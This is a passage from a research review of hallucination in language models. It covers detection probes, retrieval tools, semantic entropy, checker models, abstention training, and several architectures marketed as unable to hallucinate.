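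Probes do very well under controlled conditions. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, used matched pairs of examples in three models of about 7 billion parameters. A simple probe scored 0.952. Nearly all the signal lay in one direction, since removing that direction reduced detection to chance. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) describes a probe that reads the hidden state before the model writes anything and separates facts the model knows from facts it never gets right. The test left out the facts in between, which made the task easier.

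Probes and classifiers score lower on kinds of questions they were not trained on. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found different directions for correctness in science questions and in questions about popular misconceptions, so a probe for one did not work on the other. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on the neurons of five models in each of six subjects, and tested each classifier on the other five subjects.

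| What the probe had to detect | Models | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Known or unknown fact, before answering (*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 |
| Same | Gemma 4 12B | 0.923 |
| Same | Gemma 4 31B | 0.890 |
| Wrong answer, same subject as in training (Vaddi and Vaddi) | Five models, 3–8 billion parameters | 0.783 |
| Wrong answer, new subject (Vaddi and Vaddi) | Same five | 0.563 |
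| Right or wrong answer, from 50 labelled examples (Armstrong and colleagues) | Models of 1–8 billion parameters | 0.693 |
| Wrong scientist chosen (Hu and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.569–0.657 |

The poor result on new subjects is partly due to the choice of tasks. Vaddi and Vaddi's six subjects include moral judgments, the tone of financial news and security flaws in code, where a wrong answer may have little in common with an invented fact. The performance of Gao's classifier dropped much less between trivia and biomedicine, but both sets consist of short factual questions.

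Moving a probe to a new model is harder, because each model has its own hidden states. The successful transfers have been between closely related models. For example, Gao's classifiers were trained on post-trained models and still worked on the corresponding base models.

The scores in the first three rows fall as the models get larger. That could mean larger models' knowledge is harder to read, but three models from two families are too few to tell.

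Probes may also add little to what anyone can learn from the answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that in ordinary text generation, a classifier using ten features of the visible text did at least as well as probes. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding hidden states to other signals raised AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.060.

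*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) suggests a reason. Whether a model refuses or makes something up depends entirely on its own computation, so its activity must carry some trace of the difference. But the model may contain no trace of whether an answer is true, since that also depends on the world. If it learned a false date from its training text, its activity could look the same as it does for a correct date.

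### How size and training affect each cause

These studies point to four main causes of false answers from memory. The table shows how changes in size or training would probably affect each cause. The entries combine evidence from different models because no experiment has varied all of these together.

| Cause | More parameters | Fewer parameters | Different training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never stored the fact | Fewer gaps | More gaps | Helps if the text repeats the facts users need |
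| It stored the fact but does not recall or use it | Limited help | Not clearly tested | Training to reason first often helps |
| It treats a familiar name as a known answer | Not tested | Not tested | Should help, since post-training connects refusal to familiarity |
| It is inclined to answer whatever is asked | Slightly less easily pushed | Slightly more easily pushed | Large effect, as between GPT-4.1 and the small GPT-5 models |

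One false answer can have several causes. In the Karpathy example, Haiku apparently lacked a correct title, his familiar name weakened the refusal, and the question called for an answer. A model with more parameters might have stored the title. Training that tied refusal to knowledge of his papers, instead of familiarity with his name, could have prevented the false answer without making the model larger.

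Compressing a trained model could remove a rare fact but leave the features that respond to the name. Those features would then keep the refusal switched off, and the model would guess. This would fit Wang and Bagci's finding that damaged models confidently name the wrong capital, but nobody has yet traced these features through a model as it is compressed.

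## Trials of retrieval, checking and training to abstain

Developers can reduce hallucination without redesigning the model by giving it documents to answer from, checking its answers before a user sees them, or training it to decline when it would otherwise guess. All three methods have reduced false answers in trials, but each fails to reduce some kinds of error.

### Retrieval and the legal research tools

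In retrieval, software searches a document collection or the web for passages related to the user's question and adds the best matches to the prompt. The model then writes an answer from them, usually with citations. The search and the longer prompt make each answer slower and more expensive.

In 2023 and 2024, companies advertised retrieval as a way to stop AI tools from inventing legal cases. LexisNexis, for example, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to three legal tools that used retrieval. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they could not choose ones the tools got wrong. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without proper citations as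 incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents, partly because they answered fewer questions. When the Westlaw and Practical Law tools gave a direct answer, it was not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

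These products are now out of date, but their mistakes show how each step can fail. The search can find the wrong document. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI described a real case by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff's surname was Luther. The search can also find a relevant document that relies on outdated law. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI cited a valid case but took from it a legal standard that the Supreme Court had since overruled.

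Even when the model retrieves the right document, it can misread it. Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided in *Robers v. United States*. In another answer, it presented something the defendant had done as the court's position. The model can also add a claim that isn't in its documents, as when Westlaw's tool described a nonexistent paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules.

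Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software was removing citations to overruled cases but leaving in the claims based on them. This apparent safeguard may have made errors harder to find.

### Search-connected models in 2026

Search now works very well for short factual questions. With web search, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, which is close to the maximum because about 3% of the test's own answers are wrong. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure as a reason for building a harder test. The new test has 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, each followed by further questions in the same conversation. Models must cite sources, and outside programming, a claim counts as hallucinated if its source does not exist or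 does not support it.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it, the best result in the test. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search had a rate of 38.2%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. In many of the remaining errors, the model cites a real source for something the source does not contain. One answer cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

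When language models search the web to answer news questions, most of their errors come from the search. In February 2026, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested six search-connected models on multiple-choice questions drawn from that day's BBC reports. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, four of the six scored above 90%. Failed searches caused 38.8% of the errors, and another 32.7% came from articles that were on the right topic but did not answer the question. Models did much worse when a question contained a false premise. GPT-5 scored 19% on those questions, barely above the 17% expected from guessing at random among six options.

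Long research reports give a model more chances to make mistakes after the search. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked the citations in reports by 14 models. Among leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

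These figures measure whether the cited source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true, so a true statement with the wrong citation counts as a failure. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which the citation may not have been intended to cover. Even so, a reader can't assume that a report based on more searches has more reliable citations.

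*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced where such errors begin in three open-source research systems that each divide the work among several agents. Agents that handled one document at a time made errors in 1% to 15% of the sentences sampled. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made errors in 62%. These errors include missing citations as well as hallucinations. The agent that assembled AI-Q's final report introduced 84.7% of the report's errors, and about 31% of that agent's errors were hallucinations.

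Hirsch and colleagues then gave that agent excerpts from the sources instead of other agents' notes, and told it not to use uncited information. Together the two changes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by only 5%, but did not make the reports worse.

A report can also exaggerate what its sources show. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, used one set of agents to search the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another to search for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A model then scored how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence. On the largest of four question sets, it rated 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions as materially overstated, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. One likely cause is that systems don't read enough of what they cite. GPT-5.6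 Luna, for example, opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

### Asking the same question ten times

If a model is guessing, it will often guess differently when asked again. Semantic entropy uses this to flag doubtful answers without consulting any outside source. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had a model answer each question ten times. Software grouped answers that meant the same thing, so that "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" counted as one answer. It then calculated:

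semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*)

Here *p*(*c*) is the share of answers with meaning *c*, and the sum runs over all the meanings. Suppose a model is asked ten times which mutation the cancer drug sotorasib targets. If all ten answers are "G12C", which is correct, the entropy is 0. If six are "G12C" and four are "G12D", it is 0.67. If all ten have different meanings, it is 2.30. A developer chooses an entropy threshold above which the system declines to answer, searches for a source or warns the user.

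Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 at telling wrong answers from right ones across 30 combinations of model and task, where 0.5 is chance. A version that measured only variation in wording scored 0.691. Grouping answers by meaning can fail. In one case, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain.

The main drawback of comparing several answers is the extra computation. The software must generate about ten times as much text for ten answers as for one, and then compare them. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical method that needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance.

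Semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) isolated errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra attempts. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.88 on errors that varied but 0.46 on repeated ones, slightly worse than chance. That result follows almost directly from how the researchers defined repeated errors.

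More importantly, they found that across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Semantic entropy can therefore catch a smaller share of a larger model's mistakes.

Semantic entropy also becomes less sensitive after the first mistake in a long answer. Chakrabarti found it was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim.

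### A second model as checker

A different model may not share the first one's mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made that error every time. Tan and colleagues used this difference by feeding the first model's answers to a second model and training a classifier on the second model's internal activity. For repeated errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a classifier on that model's own activity had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a classifier on the activity of Llama 3.1 70B raised the AUROC to 0.879, and using a 3-billion-parameter Llama instead raised it to 0.845.

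*HalluHard* uses a checker that splits an answer into separate claims, searches for the cited sources and reads their full text. The checker agreed with human reviewers 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while two human reviewers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The human reviewers took around ten hours to review about 120 claims. The checker's searches for the same claims cost about $0.11, not counting the cost of running the model.

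As a hypothetical example, suppose 30 of every 100 claims are false and such a checker is right 88% of the time on both true and false claims. Deleting everything it flags would remove about 26 false claims and 8 true ones. About 6% of the remaining claims would be false, down from 30%. Real results would probably be worse, because when one model gets a claim wrong, another is more likely than usual to get it wrong too. *HalluScan* adds that a checking model has its own tendency to hallucinate and needs substantial computing power.

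### Link checkers and proof assistants

Ordinary software can check some claims without relying on a model's judgment, the simplest being whether a web link exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 3% to 13% of the links models cited were dead and had no copy in the Internet Archive, so they had probably never existed. The researchers wrote a short program that checks whether a link works and whether the Archive has a copy, and let three models use it while answering.

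| Model | Dead links before | Dead links after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visits. The check also helps only if the model acts on the result. The smaller GPT-5 nano ran the check but kept proposing links that had failed it. A working link shows only that a page exists, and many real pages do not support the claims attached to them.

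Proof assistants offer a much stronger guarantee, but only for mathematics and for software that someone has described mathematically. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, an author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from Lean's rules and the stated axioms. If a language model cites a theorem that doesn't exist or skips a necessary step, Lean rejects the proof every time. An accepted proof is valid however unreliable its author, provided the kernel has no relevant bug and the proof adds no unjustified axiom. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses.

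Lean does not check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a company wants proof that its sorting program works, and a model formalises this as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets that condition, so Lean would accept a proof that it does, even though the program is useless. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

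Lean's conventions can mislead readers too. Its main mathematics library defines division by zero as zero, so "1/0 = 0" is a theorem there. Someone who understands the subject still has to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof. Writing a formal statement also takes skill. Many questions people ask chatbots, such as what a witness said or whether a drug is safe for a patient, have no formal version that Lean could settle.

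### Rewarding "I don't know"

Training can also make a model decline when it would otherwise guess. As OpenAI argues, right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing, so the obvious remedy is to penalise a wrong answer more than an abstention. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One version of the training gave 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other was the same except that an abstention scored 0.

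The training program generates several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a model gives three wrong answers and one "I don't know". Under the right-or-wrong reward, all four score −1, so the model learns nothing from the question. Under the three-way reward, the average is −0.75 and the abstention scores 0, so training encourages it. If two answers are right, one is wrong and one is an abstention, the average is 0.25, and training discourages the abstention. The model therefore learns to decline mainly on questions it usually gets wrong.

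The next table shows the effect of the three-way reward per 1,000 questions, averaged over four tests of factual knowledge. It compares the model trained on that reward with one trained on the right-or-wrong reward and with the original model.

| Model | False answers avoided, against right-or-wrong training | Right answers lost | False answers avoided, against the original | Right answers lost |
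|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, from memory | 428 | 57 | 326 | 11 |
| Llama, with retrieved documents | 289 | 78 | 353 | none (67 gained) |
| Qwen, from memory | 577 | 100 | 485 | 41 |
| Qwen, with retrieved documents | 355 | 103 | 319 | 10 |

For Llama with documents, right-or-wrong training produced 522 right answers, 477 false ones and almost no abstentions per 1,000 questions. The three-way reward produced 444 right answers, 188 false ones and 368 abstentions. It therefore avoided 289 false answers and lost 78 right ones, or about 3.7 false answers avoided for each right one lost. If a right answer earns the user 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a false answer loses *h* points, the three-way reward is better when 289*h* is more than 78, or *h* is above 0.27. For a lawyer, *h* would easily be that high, but it might not be for someone brainstorming company names, because a bad suggestion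 does almost no harm.

Abstention seems to cause less loss, and in one case none, when the trained models are compared with the original model, because training also taught them to answer better. Comparing them with models given right-or-wrong training measures the loss more fairly, since both had the same chance to improve.

Beyond a certain point, raising the reward for abstaining loses more right answers for each false answer it prevents. Wei and colleagues varied this reward with Llama on CRAG, the test they had also used for training. Raising it from −0.5 to 0 reduced false answers by 75 per 1,000 and right answers by 11. Raising it again to 0.5 reduced false answers by only 36 more and right answers by another 61. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the size of this reward directly controls the trade-off between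 accuracy and hallucination.

Training a model to abstain can also make it decline questions it could have answered. R-Tuning, an earlier method, relabels questions the model cannot answer with "I don't know" and trains on those labels. In the *TruthRL* trial, a Llama model trained this way on factual questions then declined 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. It answered 2.4% correctly, compared with 83.0% for the original model and 84.6% for the model trained with the three-way reward.

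The three-way reward carries a similar risk. According to *KARL* (2026), a model may start abstaining too often early in training and never recover. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", they all score the same, so the model gets no signal to try answering. Newer methods adjust the reward to what the model seems to know. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did better than a fixed three-way reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, with no loss of accuracy.

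### Matching remedies to errors

The entries below combine the trial results with what each mechanism could detect. "Second model" means a checker that can read the sources.

| Kind of hallucination | Retrieval | Semantic entropy | Second model | Exact checker | Abstention training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at a fact the model lacks | Can supply the fact | Often flags it | Often flags it | Only if a database holds the fact | Often prevents it |
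| Same false answer every time | Can correct it | Misses it | Catches some | Only if a database holds the fact | Probably helps little |
| Invented link or package | Reduces it | Flags it if the name varies | Usually catches it | Catches it | May prevent it |
| Real source that does not support the claim | Often leaves it | Poorly suited | Catches many | Misses it | May prevent some |
| Invalid mathematical proof | Little help | Poorly suited | Catches some | Lean catches it | May prevent some |

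The remedies address different errors, so they can work better together. In the *TruthRL* trial, giving the original Llama documents raised its right answers from 32% to 38%, but its false answers barely changed, at 53% and 54%, because it declined fewer questions. Abstention training without documents cut false answers to 21%, with 31% right. With both documents and abstention training, the model answered 44% of questions correctly and 19% falsely, and declined the other 37%.

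## Architectures presented as free of hallucination

Retrieval, checking and abstention training do not change the basic design of the language model. Several companies and researchers propose different designs that they say cannot hallucinate, or should hallucinate less, because of how they produce an answer. Most of these designs make certain errors impossible, but they can still answer factual questions incorrectly.

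### Choosing from a list

TypeSafe AI, a San Francisco company with $40 million in seed funding, released a model called Jev in September 2026. Jev reads text but does not generate it. A developer sends it data and a list of questions, and it returns numbers. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes three kinds of question. A Noul question (short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution) asks how likely a statement is to be true. A Choice question asks for one of several options the developer has named, with a probability for each. A Score question asks for a position on a scale whose levels the developer has described.

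TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida, worked at OpenAI on the methods used to train language models to follow instructions. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) says that Jev does not write text and so "can't" hallucinate. Its possible outputs are fixed before it receives the data.

An invented fraud check shows what this guarantee covers. *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model* (Copes, 2026) explains the request format it uses. A bank sends Jev the details of a $1,900 card payment at an electronics shop in Lisbon. At the time of the payment, it was 5 a.m. in Ohio, where the cardholder lives. She has never used the card abroad. The bank asks what to do and names three options.

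| Option | Probability from Jev |
|---|---|
| Approve the payment | 0.04 |
| Hold it for a person to review | 0.11 |
| Refuse it | 0.85 |

The bank's software declines the payment, but the cardholder is on holiday in Lisbon, where it is 10 a.m., and she is replacing a stolen laptop.

A chatbot might have justified the refusal by citing a nonexistent fraud report about the shop. Jev cannot write citations, but it still made the wrong choice. If the bank had used a Noul question to ask whether the payment was fraudulent, and Jev had returned 0.93, that would have been a confident false claim. Developers can put almost any factual claim to Jev as a Noul question, including the claim that *Harlow v. Dunmore Freight* is a real case. A fixed list of options can also cause errors. If the bank had left out the option to hold the payment, Jev would have had to divide all the probability between approving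 and refusing.

According to OpenAI's proof, writing only valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether statements are valid. Jev judges statements but doesn't write them, so it can still make errors when it lacks facts. It could express that uncertainty in its probabilities. For example, if it had no information about a person's birthday, it could give each date a probability of about 1 in 365. TypeSafe's claim therefore depends on whether Jev's probabilities are reliable.

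### How reliable Jev's probabilities are

TypeSafe trains Jev with a method it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. The method aims to make answers with a probability of 80% right about 80% of the time, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). The launch offered little evidence that it does. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reports that TypeSafe had published no model card, weights or benchmark scores by 20 September. paddo's *The Thirty-Cent Judge* (2026) adds that the launch tests measured how often Jev agreed with GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, not how often it was right. Such tests count a mistake that Jev shares with the larger models as a success.

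Outsiders have since tested Jev against known answers. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, asked Jev to sort customers' messages into 77 categories. Jev chose the right category for 79.5% of them, but its average confidence was 88.1%. It reported 100% confidence for 41% of the messages, and 97.5% of those answers were right and about 13 were wrong. When it reported a confidence between 60% and 70%, it was right only 44% of the time.

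A standard way to correct overconfidence is to raise every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescale the results to sum to 1. With *T* = 2, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. Islam needed only 50 labelled messages to find a value of *T* that cut the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 9.2 to 5.9 percentage points.

This brings the probabilities closer to how often the options are actually correct, but it doesn't change which option ranks first, so Jev chooses wrongly just as often. It also cannot raise a probability of exactly 0. Jev gave the correct category a probability of 0 in 6.2% of the messages, which account for about three in ten of its errors.

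Other tests that Islam cites found different faults. One developer had Jev predict 400 rolls of a fair die. Jev predicted 1 every time, with an average probability of 82.9%, and was right 19.0% of the time. In an audit by Rafe and Das using police reports of car crashes in Texas, Jev was instead underconfident.

Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, explains why no amount of training by TypeSafe could make Jev calibrated for every customer. Calibration depends on the data as well as the model. Suppose half of one company's email is spam, and Jev correctly gives a certain kind of message a 0.7 probability of being spam. At a second company, only a tenth of email is spam, but spam and ordinary messages each look the same as at the first. The same kind of message is spam only about 21% of the time there, but Jev still returns 0.7 because it receives identical text. Molas advises customers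 to treat Jev's outputs as scores for ranking and to recalibrate them on their own labelled examples.

Jev is useful despite these faults, mainly because it is cheap. It costs $0.042 per million tokens, and paddo used it to sort 9,081 doubtful product matches in 13 minutes for 32 cents. Islam estimates that a bank aiming for 95% accuracy could let Jev handle 58% to 60% of such messages without a person. But in a study by Ibrahim and Zaki that Islam quotes, Jev did worse than the best language model on 14 of 15 text-labelling tasks, though it typically cost 1/44 as much.

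TypeSafe's own customer trial supports the same conclusion. The recruitment company Jack & Jill compared Jev with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small ordinary model, at shortlisting candidates for 150 jobs. Jev cut the cost by 88%. According to AI Engineer, its shortlists kept 94.6% of the candidates whom managers later asked to meet and Gemini's kept 93.9%, a difference that is not statistically significant.

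### Predicting actions

Scaled Cognition, which raised $100 million in June 2026, sells a model called APT (Agentic Pretrained Transformer). Unlike an ordinary language model, which predicts only tokens, APT also predicts structured objects, such as programs and queries to other systems, as Rosenbush reported in *Scaled Cognition Proposes a More ‘Reliable’ Approach to AI* (2026).

A structured action is easier to check than a paragraph. Dan Roth, the company's chief executive, gives the example of an agent that refills prescriptions and must not get any digit of the prescription number wrong. If a wrong digit produces a number that belongs to nobody, a database can reject it. If it produces another patient's number, software can catch the error by comparing names. But if the patient has two prescriptions and the agent refills the wrong one, the action would pass every database check. The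 agent could avoid that mistake only by correctly interpreting the patient's request.

The startup claims that its model will not give a wrong answer, according to Dina. Roth made a narrower claim to Rosenbush, saying that the method works because business customers need a model for a limited set of tasks, and that it would largely fail if the company tried to use it for everything. Vinod Khosla, whose firm led the investment, described APT as a separate model for the parts of a system that need high reliability, and said the software sends other parts of a request elsewhere. An ordinary language model could therefore still handle those parts and make its usual errors.

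The case for APT in these reports is based on its customers. Dina writes that Fortune 500 companies in finance, healthcare, telecoms and insurance already use it. One customer, the call-centre software company Genesys, is also an investor. Sales show that buyers find APT useful, but they do not measure how often it makes errors. Rosenbush also quotes Ion Stoica, a computer scientist with no financial stake in the company, who had been briefed on its work. Stoica stressed how much businesses need reliability, but did not report testing APT.

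### Scoring a whole solution

Logical Intelligence introduced its Kona model in January 2026. Kona is an energy-based model, which means that it gives every candidate solution a number called its energy. Low energy means that the parts of the solution fit together and satisfy the constraints. The model looks for a low-energy solution by repeated small changes:

new solution = old solution − step size × slope of the energy

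The slope points in the direction that raises the energy fastest, so the model moves the opposite way. In sudoku, a simple energy would be the number of repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes. A grid with two 5s in one row has an energy of at least 1, and replacing one of them may reduce it. Kona learns its energy function during training. Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) explains that Kona can also score unfinished solutions, find the part that breaks a constraint and revise it. A language model writes from left to right, so it usually has to rewrite a long passage to correct an early mistake.

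The company demonstrated this on hard sudoku puzzles. Kona solved 96.2% of them, in about a third of a second each. A group of language models that included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 2% overall, and GPT-5.2 did best with 6.9%, according to Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026). The computing cost about $4 for Kona and about $11,000 for the language models.

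The conditions favoured Kona. The company had trained Kona, but not the language models, on sudoku. It also stopped the language models from running code, because they could have written an ordinary program that solves any sudoku by trial and error. This is a fair test of reasoning without tools, but people who use language models for such problems would normally let them run code.

The demonstration also provides very little evidence about how Kona would handle questions of fact. A sudoku contains all the information needed to solve it, and a few lines of code can check a finished grid against the rules and withhold a wrong answer. A person's birthday, however, does not follow from any rule. All 365 dates fit the calendar equally well, so unless Kona had learned the true date, it could give a false one just as low an energy.

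Logical Intelligence assigns reasoning to Kona and keeps language models for translating to and from ordinary language, so it is not proposing Kona as a replacement for chatbots. Such a system could solve a scheduling problem perfectly and still describe the schedule wrongly to the user. The company also reports that Aleph, its software for coordinating Kona, language models and other tools, achieved a near-perfect score on PutnamBench, a set of difficult mathematics problems. A proof assistant can check the formal proofs of these problems, so any guarantee of correctness there comes from the proof assistant.

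Alexi Gladstone and colleagues applied the same idea to text in research on energy-based transformers, which appeared at the 2026 ICLR conference. Their model scores how well a possible next token fits the text so far. It starts from a random guess and improves it over several steps, taking more steps when a prediction is hard if needed. In experiments with models of up to about 800 million parameters, performance improved up to 35% faster with scale than that of standard transformers. However, the language experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not how often they stated falsehoods. The model also learns its scoring by learning to predict text, and OpenAI's theory of hallucination covers any model that predicts text well, whatever its design.

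### A writer without facts

Cringely's company, 2Brains, keeps verified facts in a separate store and uses a small language model only to put them into sentences. The company says it trained this model with the facts taken out, so that it learned grammar and tone but nothing about the world. If the store holds no answer, the system replies that it cannot verify one.

This is a strict form of retrieval. In an ordinary retrieval system, the model may add something it memorized in training. A model that had memorized nothing could not do that, so the design would remove one source of error if the training works as the company describes.

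But a writer can state a falsehood without adding any facts. If the store supplies "Birch owes Acme $5,000", the writer can reverse the debt with exactly the same words: "Acme owes Birch $5,000". To catch this error, the system has to compare the finished answer with its source. 2Brains says its system does this, but much of the guarantee depends on that check, and the company has kept the method secret while it seeks a patent.

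Removing knowledge from the language model may also make it harder to use the facts in the store. Suppose an employee asks whether the company still has an office in Portugal, and the only relevant record is that the Lisbon office closed in March. Either the language model or the store must contain the fact that Lisbon is in Portugal. Otherwise the system will decline to answer, even though the record bears directly on the question.

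The company claims to have more than doubled the published baseline on HERB, which would mean a score of at least 66, against 32.96 for the GPT-4o agent that Choubey and colleagues tested. That would be a strong result, since their agent scored only 43.41 even when its search was limited to records about the right product. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76.55 when it received all of that product's records at once. But the baseline dates from mid-2025, and GPT-4o is much weaker than current models. The score also combines GPT-4o's ratings of written answers with the overlap between the names or links in an answer and the correct ones, so it is not simply the share of answers that were right.

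HERB also gives evidence that a model can fail even with the right records. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored zero on 71 of the 815 answerable questions when given exactly the records it needed. Choubey and colleagues examined 50 of these failures and found that the model had reasoned badly in 32, ignored some of the records in 16, and not answered in two. One common mistake was to list people who had only discussed an earlier version of a product as if they had worked on it. Every name in such an answer is in the records, so a rule against inventing facts would not catch the error.

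The 2Brains figures come from the company's own test. Another laboratory could check them by running the system on HERB and reporting both its answer quality and the share of unanswerable questions it recognised. The best agent at recognising unanswerable questions, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified 63.66% of them but scored only 25.41 for answer quality.

### Changing an ordinary model from within

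Resect AI, a startup that attracted attention in September 2026, keeps the ordinary language model and intervenes in its internal workings. It published a 0.6-billion-parameter fact checker that scored 72.30%, compared with 64.93% for the model it was built from.

An improvement of more than seven points in such a small model is worthwhile, and it supports the view that some tasks do not need a large one. But a fact checker judges claims written by something else, so the result does not show how often an assistant would state falsehoods after the same kind of intervention. A score of 72.30% is also far from a guarantee. Simhi's experiments suggest that such methods are limited, since changing a model's hidden state rarely corrected errors on questions the model had never got right.

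Chakrabarti and Balachundhar proposed a different change in 2025, which they call neural diversity. Their model processes the same text through several parallel streams and combines the results. This helps only if the streams make different mistakes. If each of *P* streams has errors with variance σ², and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, then the variance of their average is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*P*)

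Averaging four streams removes only 15% of the variance at a correlation of 0.8, but 60% at a correlation of 0.2. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar therefore gave each stream its own small set of extra parameters and penalized streams during training for producing similar internal representations.

The researchers tested the method on a model with about half a billion parameters. It reduced hallucination by 14.6% on average across their tests, and by 25.6% at best, without lowering general accuracy. At the average reduction, a model that hallucinated on half of its answers would still do so on about 43% of them. This is the clearest factuality result among the research designs, but the researchers have yet to show that it holds in a large model. In the formula, the variance falls towards ρσ², the part that all the streams share, as *P* grows, so combining the streams will not correct an error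 that all of them have learned, such as a false date.

### Adding logic

Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network, which learns from examples, with symbolic rules like those of formal logic. Artur d'Avila Garcez, a computer scientist in London and one of the field's founders, has argued that they are the solution to hallucination. In the cycle he describes, researchers extract rules from a partly trained network, build them back into it, and continue training. People can read the rules, and the network should need fewer examples.

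What such a system can guarantee depends on how it uses the rules. Logic tensor networks, which Garcez helped to develop, turn each rule into a number between 0 and 1 and train the network to raise it. One version scores the rule "if *A*, then *B*" as:

truth of the rule = 1 − *a* + *a* × *b*

Here *a* and *b* are the degrees to which the network treats *A* and *B* as true. Suppose the rule is that a patient allergic to penicillin should get a warning. If the network assigns 0.9 to the allergy and 0.8 to the warning, the rule scores 0.82. Training pushes the score towards 1 but doesn't guarantee that it gets there, so the network can still break the rule. Experiments with logic tensor networks have mostly used small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, which provide little evidence about factual answers.

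Other systems enforce their rules strictly. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, a language model of about 150 million parameters suggests points and lines to add to a diagram, and a separate program draws conclusions using fixed rules of geometry. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. In 2024 the system solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is a good example of a small model made reliable by design, in a subject where a few rules determine what is true.

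Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, tries to merge learning and logic completely in tensor logic, a programming language that he proposed in 2025. It rests on the observation that a logical rule and the arithmetic in a neural network can take the same form. The rule that *x* is the aunt of *z* if *x* is the sister of some *y* who is a parent of *z* becomes:

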